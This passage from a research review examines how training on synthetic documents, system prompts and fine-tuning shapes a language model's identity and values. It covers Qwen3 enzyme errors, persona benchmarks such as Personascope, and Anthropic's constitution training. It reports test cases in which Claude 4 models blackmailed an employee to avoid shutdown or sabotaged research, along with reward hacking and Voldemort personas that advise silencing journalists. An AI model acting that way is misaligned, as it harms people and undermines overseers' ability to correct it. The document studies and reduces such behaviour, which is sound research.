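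Two tests would separate these explanations. Researchers could measure the original model's probability for each false answer and compare harmful and harmless errors that start out equally likely. They could also train another copy on documents that state the chemical claims as plain facts and don't mention Qwen3. Telling users that nickel carbonyl needs high temperatures wouldn't conflict with the model's values if it had learned the claim as fact, so those values wouldn't make the claim harder to learn. If the model learned the nickel claim from these documents as easily as the lipoic acid claim, implausibility couldn't explain the earlier difference between them.

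### Habits and knowledge limits

A description can also cover what a model knows. The researchers taught Qwen3-32B many true facts, mostly from 2025, such as Mark Carney's election win in Canada. They also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model that faithfully predicted Qwen3 should decline to answer questions about Carney's win, even though it has learned about it.

It rarely did. The refusal rates were:

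| System prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Claude | 2% |
| Short Qwen3 prompt | 5% |
| Long Qwen prompt | 6% |
| Role-play as Qwen3 | 17% |

The order fits the predictor reading, but the differences are small. Before the model learned the facts, it refused 36–56% of the time, so learning them mattered far more than the model's name. The long prompt also gave a cutoff of January 2025 and told Qwen to acknowledge that it might not know about later events, so some of the refusals under that prompt may just follow that instruction.

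Descriptions of habits gave results closer to those for harmless errors. One set of documents claimed that Qwen3 refuses innocent questions about China, and after training, the model refused more often when named as Qwen3. In one pair of answers, it declined to suggest gifts for a funeral in Beijing when named as Qwen3, but recommended snacks, tea and liquor when named as Claude. Another set claimed that Qwen very often uses the name "Thorne", and the model also picked up that habit when named as Qwen.

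Unlike the false beliefs, the China habit also appeared when the documents were in context. But the system prompt made little difference in that case, and the model scored higher as Claude than as Qwen3, the opposite of what we would expect if it were attributing the habit to itself. Reading about refusals over China probably made the model more cautious about the subject under either identity. A change in behaviour after reading a self-description therefore doesn't show that the model applied the description to itself.

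The researchers also repeated the reward-hacking study with documents about Qwen. One corpus described Qwen as cheating more than other models, and the other described it as cheating less. The researchers then measured political sycophancy. Under the short Qwen3 prompt, sycophancy rose after training on the first corpus and fell after training on the second. Under the Claude prompt, it was about the same after both. However, the long Qwen prompt gave results similar to having no system prompt, so naming the model didn't always affect the results.

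### Obeying the name

The results don't settle whether the model was predicting how Qwen3 would answer or just obeying the prompt that named it. Developers train models to take on characters that operators assign. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, allows an operator to have Claude answer as "Aria from TechCorp", with a different name and personality. If Alibaba trained Qwen3 in a similar way, the model could give false answers about enzymes because it is good at following system prompts. The researchers consider this very plausible.

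The role-play prompt roughly shows how much a direct instruction can add. It produced the highest rate of false answers about lipoic acid and was the only prompt that led to the Tide Pod error. The model could therefore act out more of the description than it did when a prompt only gave it the name.

The context distillation test that the researchers propose would help show whether the shorter prompt also works as an instruction. The questions used to train the name into the model would have to leave out enzymes, or the model could just memorise the false answers.

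Two other controls would help. Researchers could train Qwen3-32B on documents about an error of Claude's and then tell it that it is Claude. If it adopted Claude's error as readily as Qwen3's, the effect would have little to do with the model's own identity. They could also give the model another name but mention Qwen3 in passing, for instance as a product the operator used to offer. This would show whether the word "Qwen3" alone is enough to elicit what the model learned from the documents.

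| What the name might do | Name trained in, no system prompt | Documents about Claude, model told it is Claude | Qwen3 mentioned, another name assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a performance | Few false answers | As many as for Qwen3 | Few |
| Set which character the model predicts | Many | As many as for Qwen3 | Few |
| Remind the model of the documents | Few | As many as for Qwen3 | Many |
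| Match the description to the model's own identity | Many | Fewer than for Qwen3 | Few |

The results with no system prompt already count somewhat against the last row. Post-training should have taught Qwen3-32B its name, yet the model gave fewer false answers about lipoic acid without a system prompt than with one that named it. Perhaps it learned its name but doesn't retrieve it when a user asks about an enzyme. The amnesiac in the earlier example could have the same trouble even after learning that he is Brad Pitt, if nothing reminded him of this when his medicine was due.

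An easier check is to look for signs of obedience in the model's reasoning, as Sutradhar and Roger did for false facts in the prompt. In one of their tests, the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt in 30% of replies, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. A line like "I should answer as Qwen3 would" in Qwen3-32B's reasoning would be good evidence of obedience. Its absence would be weaker evidence against obedience, since a model can follow an instruction without mentioning it.

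### Why the documents did so little in context

Taken at face value, the comparison favors training. Training on the documents led the model to make harmless errors, but putting the same documents in the original model's context did not change its answers about lipoic acid. The system prompt identified the model as Qwen3, and the documents described Qwen3's error. The result therefore goes against the expectation that prompts should work at least as well as training once the context makes clear whom a description is about.

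But the context held at most 30,000 tokens, while training used about 20 million. The placement of the documents was also strange, because a user who pastes in thirty articles about an AI's mistake, asks whether they are in English and then brings up the same subject seems to be testing the model, or at least warning it. The articles also contained the right answer, so the model could read it just before replying. The researchers acknowledge that the setup was crude and suggest putting the documents outside the user's and assistant's turns.

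They also suggest that safety training may have taught the model not to adopt odd behaviour attributed to it in the context. The China result is compatible with this, because safety training is unlikely to discourage a model from refusing more questions.

Operators also usually address the model as "you" when they set an identity, rather than pasting in articles, so a more realistic comparison would put the description in the system prompt in the second person. Habits would suit this test better than errors. "You often mention the name Thorne" is an ordinary instruction, but "you wrongly believe that this enzyme works without lipoic acid" gives the model the correct fact while requiring it to act on the false one.

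### Claims marked as false

The Qwen3 documents rely on the model distinguishing what Qwen3 believes from what is true. There is good reason to doubt that training on documents preserves such distinctions. When Slocum and colleagues labelled their training documents as false, belief fell only for egregious claims, such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F. One label was a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false.

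When the group asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised that the documents were false. The notice therefore works as a warning when a model reads it in a prompt but does little when the model trains on it. The group suggests that the model may not use its ability to judge documents during training, or that it may recognise that the documents are false and absorb their content anyway.

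The training objective makes this less surprising. A notice takes up a few dozen tokens, and the hundreds that follow describe a world in which bakers use 450°F. The model lowers its loss by predicting all of these tokens, and the loss does not measure whether it treats the claims as true. The model could learn to expect such claims only after a notice, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Sutradhar and Roger ran into a related problem when choosing a learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. They wanted a model to treat a false fact as true only when the fact appeared in a marked slot in the prompt. This worked at the lowest of three rates, but at two and four times that rate, the model also treated the training facts as true when the slot was absent. The slot stated the fact rather than warning against it, so this isn't a direct test of disclaimers, but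 it shows that stronger training can make a model accept a claim outside the context it was meant to be limited to.

Qwen3-32B mostly got the enzymes right under Claude's name, probably partly because of how the documents were worded. The Qwen3 documents stated both the error and the correct answer, so training on them also taught the model to predict the correct answer. The notice in the cake experiment declared a document false without giving the correct temperature. Attributing the error to a named character may also have led the model to associate the error with that character, much as an instruction to pretend kept the model from adopting false claims in the belief-depth study. To compare these explanations, researchers could write documents that attribute the error to Qwen3, place a general notice of falsehood at the top and leave out the correct answer. If the model then made the error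 as Claude too, the correct answers had been preventing it.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a warning after training. They told their models in a system message that fine-tuning had given them false information, then asked what share of AI users had each kind of motive. The estimates still differed depending on each model's training corpus. A disclaimer seems to work best when the model reads it alongside the claim, before training has put the claim into the weights.

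### Training that still needs a cue

The Qwen3 results suggest that when a model is trained on a description of a named character, training may store the behaviour while the prompt determines how much of it appears. People who compare trained and prompted identities usually assume that a trained identity works without a prompt, which is roughly right when the training teaches a claim about cakes.

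Researchers can measure this by comparing the effect of the name before and after training. With B(θ, s) again for the rate of a behaviour, θ_0 for the original weights and θ_D for the weights after training on the documents, the part that depends on the name is

[B(θ_D, Qwen3) − B(θ_D, Claude)] − [B(θ_0, Qwen3) − B(θ_0, Claude)].

The second bracket removes any effect the names already had. For example, suppose the original gpt-oss-20b picks American cheese 12% of the time under any name. After training on documents about its preference, it picks American cheese 60% of the time when a prompt names it as gpt-oss-20b and 20% of the time when a prompt names it as Claude. Then 40 points of the 48-point increase under its own name depend on the name, and the other 8 also appear under Claude's name.

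Post-training can also connect the model to the described character. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections into about 10% of the documents in a model's pretraining data. In each reflection, an assistant character commented on the document in the first person, in line with a written constitution. They then trained the model on conversations and tested it on moral dilemmas with a safe and a risky option. A model with 3 billion parameters chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than one pretrained without reflections.

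That improvement depended on the conversations matching the character from pretraining. When the group used the same user requests but kept the original datasets' answers, the values from pretraining did not carry over to the dilemmas. Matching the special token that marked the assistant's voice had only a small effect. The group uses the term persona binding for the process that links the assistant to the earlier character. The link depended mostly on the assistant writing like that character, whereas in the Qwen3 experiments it often depended on a name in the prompt.

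Once the connection existed, the assistant could use information that post-training never mentioned. The group removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained on the rest, and checked whether the assistant still cited the article when it was relevant. On average, the assistant did so at 21% of its usual rate, and it cited four of the five articles tested at least occasionally. A model without the reflections never cited them.

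The reflections demonstrate a character's judgement rather than only describing it. In smaller models, rewriting them in the third person removed most of the gain in following the constitution. If that holds more widely, articles about "the model" may be a poor way to give a model values unless it also learns, from later training or a prompt, that the articles are about itself. This can't be a strict rule, because third-person documents about Claude did change how often models cheated.

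Minder and colleagues describe the binding as brittle, but some traits depended on the marker before the assistant's reply much more than others did. When they changed that marker at test time, the models became much easier to persuade to give harmful answers, but their choices in the dilemmas barely changed.

The choice of system prompt can affect the results of testing a document-trained identity. A test with no system prompt could miss a habit that appears when an operator's prompt names the model. If the test uses the developer's name for the model, it could overstate how much of the habit will remain when a company deploys the same model under another name, such as Aria.

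## Behavioural test batteries for prompted and fine-tuned characters

The Qwen3 documents each described one error or habit. Other researchers have given models whole characters, such as Lord Voldemort or a sarcastic assistant, and tested them on many questions. Two of these studies seem to disagree. In one, a two-sentence system prompt produced a character at least as firm as fine-tuning did. In the other, models kept their fine-tuned characters under instructions that often made them drop prompted ones.

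### Thirty items and two scores

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 items and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. Some of the items count toward two scores that range from 0 to 1.

Persona-adoption depth measures how firmly the model holds the identity. It combines five measures: how often the model introduces itself as the character, how rarely it admits to being an AI, how rarely it recognises that it is playing a part, whether it stays in character under pressure, and whether it puts the character ahead of the assistant role. One pressure item is a request to step out of any character and answer as the language model it really is.

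Value drift measures how much a character changes the model's behaviour. Its six measures include refusing fewer harmful requests, giving way over a nine-turn conversation, and claiming knowledge the character couldn't have. Most measure movement towards harm, so a character with good values scores low however much it changes the model, and a harmless preference, such as a taste for American cheese, wouldn't affect the score. Marie Curie, the harmless control, produced almost no value drift even when the model adopted her identity deeply.

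The other characters were Voldemort, Stalin and Darth Vader. The group tested system prompts and in-context examples on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. It fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and only as Voldemort and Stalin, so its comparison of training with prompting is limited to that model and those two characters.

### Four Voldemorts

The group made GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in four ways. All four gave his name when asked who they were, but behaved quite differently. The last column summarises published answers to a question about how a leader could silence critical journalists.

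| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift | Advice on silencing journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 example exchanges in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuning, with the character tied to special tags | 0.59 | 0.09 | Restrictive media laws and national-security charges |
| Fine-tuning without tags | 0.72 | 0.41 | Find something compromising to use as leverage |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Turn the public against them, in Voldemort's voice |

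For both Voldemort and Stalin, the system prompt matched or beat fine-tuning without tags on every identity measure. Fine-tuning did better on a few value measures, including open questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned Voldemort was also good at explaining away contradictions. In one transcript, after answering a programming question, it insisted that it must have mastered Python on its travels.

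The result held under three other prompts that told the model to stay in character, with depths of 0.91 to 0.96 and value drift of 0.56 to 0.66. Cutting the prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort" left depth at 0.85, above the fine-tuned model's 0.72, but reduced value drift to 0.18, below the fine-tuned model's 0.41. So the name alone established the identity, and most of the bad conduct came from the instruction to answer in character. If the test is whether a trait appears without being requested, fine-tuning did better on values than the name alone.

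A model can also hold an identity firmly without any change in its values. Berczi and colleagues tested Spiral, a mystical persona that a short recursive prompt brings out in GPT-4o. Its adoption depth was 0.81, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests. They also tested Thor, a name that models at the UK AI Security Institute took on after training on reward hacking had made them broadly misaligned. When they recreated Thor with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints, the model gave the name in all eight samples but also refused all 40 requests.

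The group never saw a model's values drift far unless it also adopted the identity. But they had chosen every configuration to produce a persona, so models that turn harmful without taking a new name would rarely have appeared.

### How far to trust the scores

Most configurations had only eight samples per item, although the four Voldemorts had 32. The confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, so a second fine-tuned Voldemort might score differently from the first. GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, as a second judge, gave the four Voldemorts almost the same depth scores and ranked them in the same order, but scored the prompted version's value drift at 0.58 instead of 0.64.

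The wording of the questions mattered much more than the judge. Several early findings collapsed when the group replaced leading questions with open ones:

| Item | Leading wording | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Subordinate aide" probe of the tagged fine-tuned model, which asks it to step out of character | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Voldemort's rationalisation of what he knows | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Models with tagged personas acknowledging that they are playing a part | 0.95 | 0.45 |

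The main scores use the open wording, so the leading questions didn't inflate them. But if rephrasing a question can lower a score from 0.80 to zero, a gap like the one between 0.72 and 0.99 should count for less than its size suggests, at least until another set of questions reproduces it.

### What the fine-tuned Voldemort learned from

Berczi and colleagues describe the tagged version as trained on "benign tagged facts". This suggests that the fine-tuning data, which were not documents about Voldemort, followed the method of their earlier work. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about Hitler's life, answered in the first person. Asked where he was born, for example, the speaker says Austria, near the German border.

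Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that training a model on ninety facts about one historical figure can change its whole persona. Each fact is harmless, and none identifies the man on its own. Yet the trained model takes on his identity and gives different, sometimes harmful answers about ethics and everyday life. They call this weird generalisation. On the persona selection account, it happens because a single character explains the training answers better than ninety unrelated facts do.

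If Personascope used data of this kind, the fine-tuned Voldemort belongs with chat transcripts in the two-by-two table of place and form, as a demonstration stored in the weights. In such data, the character talks about himself but doesn't give advice about journalists, so the model has to generalise from his biography to his values. The system prompt contains Voldemort's name and an instruction to act like him. The comparison therefore can't show how a system prompt would perform against SDF.

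The in-context examples make a fairer comparison, because they also consist of questions with first-person answers. Here training did better, with a depth of 0.72 against 0.48 and value drift of 0.41 against 0.09. The fine-tuned model probably had more facts to learn from and was trained on them several times, which may explain some of the difference.

Examples in the context are even less effective when they don't point to a famous character. In the earlier post, putting up to 90 archaic bird names in the context produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on such names can produce one. Even with a famous character, the model may treat the examples as a puzzle. A reader who tried the Hitler facts on Llama 3.3 70B got replies saying that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. The group replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas set by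 examples in the context are largely role-play.

The trained identity was more resistant to contrary evidence after longer training. The group put ordinary AI answers in the fine-tuned model's context, such as a statement that it has no body and so wears no glasses. After two passes over the data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary answers restored 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as him 99% of the time, and the contrary answers restored only 14% of the lost alignment.

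One model had learned to be Hitler only inside special tags, where it identified as him 60% of the time. Answers that contradicted this identity cut that rate to zero when they included the tags, but raised it to 72% when they didn't. The effect of contrary text on a trained identity can therefore depend on whether the text includes the tags used in training.

### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used much more elaborate training data in *Open Character Training*. They trained eleven characters into each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most of the characters are styles of assistant, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving or over-apologetic, but one hides malice behind helpful advice.

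Each character starts from a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease", and is then trained in two stages.

In the distillation stage, a larger model answers questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student answers the same questions without it. The student then learns to prefer the teacher's replies to its own through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the report's earlier symbols, with y⁺ for the teacher's reply and y⁻ for the student's, the main part of the loss is

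−log σ( β [ log( p_θ′(y⁺ | x) / p_θ(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p_θ′(y⁻ | x) / p_θ(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

The constant β, here 0.1, scales the comparison with the original model. The loss falls as the in-character reply gains probability relative to the ordinary one, so training directly favours the character's voice over the student's usual one. Fine-tuning on biographical facts makes Voldemort's answers more likely without comparing them with the assistant's.

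In the introspection stage, the distilled model writes more training data for itself. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, for instance by writing a long encyclopedia biography of its character. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing the same character on both sides. Training on these 12,000 transcripts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. Because the biographies are self-descriptions, this stage is closer to SDF than anything in Personascope is, although the model writes them as the character and in chat format.

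The group then tested whether instructions could make the models drop their characters. They took 500 ordinary user prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as one telling the model to drop any act and reply as its "real identity" would. A classifier had to identify from each reply which of the eleven characters the model had. It would fail if the reply sounded like a generic assistant.

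Models often dropped characters set by system prompts. Steering vectors maintained the characters much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models did best on average, ahead of models trained only by distillation. Their replies were also more coherent than prompted ones. A judge model preferred them in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, where the difference was about the size of the error.

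The instruction to drop any role-play is a harder test for a prompted model than for a trained one. A model prompted to be sarcastic can fail just by following the latest instruction, since answering as a normal assistant is a reasonable way to obey it, whereas a trained model has no such prompt to drop. The test does show that training changes what the model does by default, which is what the group wanted to know.

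Another test had no instruction to stop. The original model answered a user's question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then had to continue when the user asked for more. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, the classifier scored as follows:

| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
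| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Introspection made the models much better at ignoring the ordinary reply already in the context. The group reports no results for prompted models on this test, so the test supports the second stage of training but doesn't show whether training beats prompting.

These characters also depend on the chat format. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reproduced the high scores in chat (0.86 to 0.94), then had the same models work as agents that call tools and send emails. On the text of the emails, the classifier scored only 0.29 to 0.55. The original models scored close to chance, about 0.09, so some of the character carried over. A commenter pointed out that a model might drop its character when writing any email, even in an ordinary chat, and nobody has yet tested this. Without results from a prompted model on the same task, it is also unclear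 whether prompting or fine-tuning loses more of the character.

### Testing the explanations

A commenter on Personascope was sceptical of its main result because Open Character Training had found a large gap in the opposite direction. They asked whether the results differed because a 70-billion-parameter model follows system prompts much better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

The best evidence on this comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who used both fine-tuning and Open Character Training on the same two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. Their characters were fifteen historical figures and types, such as Darwin and a Victorian spiritualist. Model size made almost no difference to how well a system prompt alone worked in ordinary conversation. The large model gave the character's identity in 100% of answers and the small one in 96%. When a judge rated how far their answers to open questions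 reflected the character's worldview, the large model scored 59.0 out of 100 and the small one 58.8.

The next test covered the characters' outdated beliefs, such as Darwin's belief that an aether carries light. The model was given a prewritten turn stating the belief, then told that many experts disagree. A model fine-tuned on 300 in-character replies defended the belief 14% of the time at 70 billion parameters and 17% at 8 billion. After Open Character Training, the rates were 62% and 42%. Models given only system prompts or in-context examples defended the belief less often than models trained either way. The extra training made more difference in the larger model, which counts against the idea that prompts become as effective as thorough training when models are larger.

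The trained models kept the character's system prompt during these tests, so the results show what training adds to a prompt but not how well training works alone. The models also often gave up the belief while still speaking as Darwin. A prompted character can therefore keep its name under pressure, as Personascope found, and still abandon its beliefs. The two studies conflict less when identity and belief are measured separately.

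The choice of character probably matters too. Voldemort and Stalin appear often in the pretraining data, so a short prompt can evoke a detailed character. When Sturgeon and colleagues put 32 biographical facts in Llama's context, it adopted the identities of the more famous figures 80–100% of the time and never adopted those of some obscure ones. A prompt has less pretraining data to draw on when the identity is invented, such as a model with a particular taste in cheese. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, since a model has also learned what sarcasm is from pretraining, and Open Character Training helped even with figures as famous as Darwin.

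Both studies told the model to stop playing a character, in quite similar words, so the kind of attack explains less than it might seem to. They differed more in what they measured afterwards. Personascope mainly checked whether the model still claimed to be Voldemort, while Maiya and colleagues checked whether a model's replies to unrelated questions still had its character's style. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

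Differences in training data seem the most likely explanation. The fine-tuned Voldemort was probably trained on about ninety biographical answers, whereas Open Character Training uses preference pairs that penalise the ordinary assistant, followed by 12,000 introspection transcripts. On the same models and characters, moving from simple fine-tuning to this fuller method made the characters defend their beliefs much more often. The Voldemort fine-tuning is therefore much weaker than Open Character Training, and a good system prompt can beat the weaker method without beating the stronger one.

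Testing this directly would take fairly little work. Researchers could take the Darwin that Sturgeon and colleagues trained into Llama 3.3 70B, remove its system prompt, and run both sets of tests on it and on the original Llama prompted to be Darwin. They should also include a model taught its character through third-person documents, since neither study tested one. Models taught false facts this way resist argument well, but results for facts about subjects such as baking are weak evidence of whether a model would keep calling itself Darwin.

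### Which models accept a new character

Adoption of a character depends as much on the model as on the method. With the Voldemort system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified itself as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Its adoption depth was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. In-context examples had little effect on Claude. It mostly answered the identity questions as itself and rarely refused them, so refusals don't explain its low scores.

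Berczi and colleagues think that Anthropic's character and safety training makes Claude resist personas. If so, Claude's weak adoption is evidence that trained identities are strong, because the identity Anthropic trained into it held up against one set by a prompt. It would also mean that a prompt's success on GPT-4.1 reflects the weakness of that model's assistant identity as much as the power of prompts. The group didn't fine-tune Claude, so nobody knows whether that would have overcome its resistance.

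Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, adjusted how readily open models take on a prompted role by shifting their internal activations. A model told to be a lawyer typically offers legal advice while still calling itself a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant's end of the axis, it more often took on the lawyer's identity fully, and a stronger push produced a mystical or theatrical voice. The balance between these two effects varied by model. How much of a prompted role a model accepts therefore depends partly on how close its activations stay to those of the default assistant.

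Training that has nothing to do with character can change this readiness as well. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Their explanation is that the reward filters styles. If p(s) is the original probability of a style s and μ(s) is how often that style leads to a correct answer, training gives the style a probability proportional to

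p(s) [ 1 + (e^{1/β} − 1) μ(s) ],

where a smaller β lets training depart further from the original model. Suppose e^{1/β} is 10, and a model starts out equally likely to answer like a textbook, which gets 80% of problems right, or like a kindergartener, which gets 20% right. The two styles then have weights of 8.2 and 2.8, and the childlike style falls from 50% to 25%. The reward never mentions style, but the style that produces errors becomes rarer.

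The group first compared publicly available models. When both were asked to solve maths problems as a kindergartener, Llama 3.1 8B sounded more like one than Qwen3-32B in 50% of comparisons and less like one in 33%. Qwen3-32B is much larger and had been through this kind of training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the group also trained copies of a single model. They measured stability by dividing a model's lowest accuracy under any persona by its highest, and also scored how consistently it played roles.

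| Training | Stability on MATH-500 | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Supervised training on solutions | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with varied personas in the prompt | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Reinforcement learning moved both numbers in the expected direction, but only slightly. Supervised training on the solutions reduced role-play much more, so the controlled comparison doesn't support blaming reinforcement learning in particular. Training on maths in a single voice may be enough to weaken a model's response to persona prompts. Adding random personas to the prompts during training reversed the decline in role-play, so developers can train a model to adopt prompted roles without losing accuracy.

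A model that takes a character easily from a prompt may still be hard to train. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a constitution for an agent that is careful with its resources, but only to a degree. The agent values an amount of money x at

u(x) = −e^{−0.01x}.

A 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38 to the character, so it would prefer a certain $40. It would still choose a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. The researchers put the constitution in the prompts of four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, then used context distillation to train it into copies of each.

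When prompted with the constitution, all four models followed it about equally well. After training, both Gemma models roughly matched their prompted versions on the main test, while both Qwen models improved early and then levelled off well below theirs. Each family included a smaller and a larger model, so size doesn't explain the difference between families. Whether training appears to work as well as prompting therefore depends on which family is tested.

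The ranking changed again when the group altered the form of the question, for example by placing the choice inside a longer task. The best trained versions of the two Qwen models then made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, more often than the prompted versions did. Each was the best of twelve trained versions, so the comparison somewhat favours training. Still, the trained character did better specifically where a prompt's wording fitted the task less closely.

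Training also worked better on all four models when the constitution described the character through statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", than when it gave procedures for the agent to follow whenever a decision involved its resources.

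## What lasts through further training

Developers often keep training a model after giving it an identity, for example by rewarding it for solving coding problems or adapting it for a customer. This training can't erode a system prompt, which isn't in the weights, but a prompt present during training can change what the model learns. In the reward-hacking study at Anthropic, most effects of training on documents weakened under realistic post-training, but later work has found some effects that last.

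### Claude's constitution and the blackmail tests

Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic came to use documents to train its commercial models. They wanted to correct a failure in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes tried to blackmail an employee in one fictional test. In that test, the model reads a company's email and learns that the employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

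The group traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think a test full of emails and tools looked so different from those chats that the model treated it as the opening of a dramatic story, and then behaved the way pretraining had made likely for an AI in such a story.

The effect of the model's name fits this explanation. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Some of the benefit of safety training therefore seems to depend on the name, as some of Qwen3's errors about enzymes did. Another possible explanation is that an unfamiliar name makes the scenario look more like fiction.

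The group trained the model on fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, to change its predictions of how AIs in general behave. The stories didn't target blackmail or the other tests. After the same chat training, the model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often than the one trained without them.

The group then combined stories with documents about the constitution itself. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, like a student's report on a country's constitution. A large combined corpus that emphasized stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison of corpus sizes, the rate fell from over 60% to 25% and was still falling at around 350 million tokens, so a larger corpus might reduce it further.

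Some of the stories portrayed good "mental health", such as an AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism well. Adding about 12,000 of these to the earlier documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The group doesn't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

Among the group's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is encouraging, because a model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. But it doesn't prove that recall changed the behaviour, since a larger corpus could improve both separately.

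The model also scored differently on open-ended questions depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The difference remained when the later conversations included good answers based on the constitution, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model whose developer has trained it extensively to be Claude. The group concludes that the model is not fully attached to the Claude persona. A useful control would be to put the constitution in a system prompt addressed to "you" and see whether the difference shrinks.

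### Conversations that explain the reasons

The group also tried conversations as well as documents, and some of the conversations worked very well. The table shows average misbehaviour in three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Conversations added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The assistant passes up a chance to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
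| The same, but the assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The group used the looser form of context distillation to get the reasoning about values, with a prompt containing instructions for openness and respect for rules. The prompt therefore helped create a trained disposition.

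The results from the advice conversations are more surprising. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the model could not have passed the tests by copying what it did in a near-identical situation. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the group skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better.

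These rates aren't directly comparable with the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, which came from other models and a single test. Still, a substantial amount of blackmail remained after training on the documents, while a small set of good conversations nearly eliminated misbehaviour in similar tests. The group recommends using both the documents and the conversations.

### Reinforcement learning in the same direction

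Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvement would last by using reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour in four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class. Before this, one version had received only generic chat and tool-use training. The other three had been trained on the constitution documents and then on different sets of conversations.

The models trained on the documents kept their advantage in the blackmail-type tests, questions about the constitution, and a broader automated assessment. The group also reports that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

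This is good evidence that a described character can survive RL, but the RL in this case rewarded roughly the behavior the documents described. RL that rewards only working code might weaken the character, and RL that rewards cheating would directly oppose it. The group doesn't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude and has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models because Anthropic doesn't release their weights. Anthropic warns that its tests cover a limited set of situations, that most experiments used small and medium-sized models, and that other developers might get different results. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail-type tests, but its training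 combined several of these methods with other changes, so the result can't be attributed to the documents alone.

### Documents or questions and answers

Anthropic's researchers found that documents taught the constitution better than chats did, particularly in tests of recall. But for knowledge in general, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) found in *From Style to Facts* that models generalised much better from questions and answers than from articles. They ran a large set of fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The models also had trouble using what they had learned in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

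The order of training may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic trained its model on documents and then on conversations, which could teach it how to use what it had read. If no conversations follow, the questions and answers may have to teach both the facts and how to use them. Anthropic also tested whether the model made up answers, so the measures differed too.

Documents may therefore work best as preparation for other training. In its experiments on model spec midtraining, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its specification and then on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behaviour. The documents improved the result at every number of examples tested. However, *Shallow Beliefs* describes an earlier study by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger in which adding documents to conversations based on a constitution did not improve alignment.

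### Descriptions during pretraining

If a late addition to training is easy to erase, an earlier one might last longer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice and either behaved well or misbehaved.

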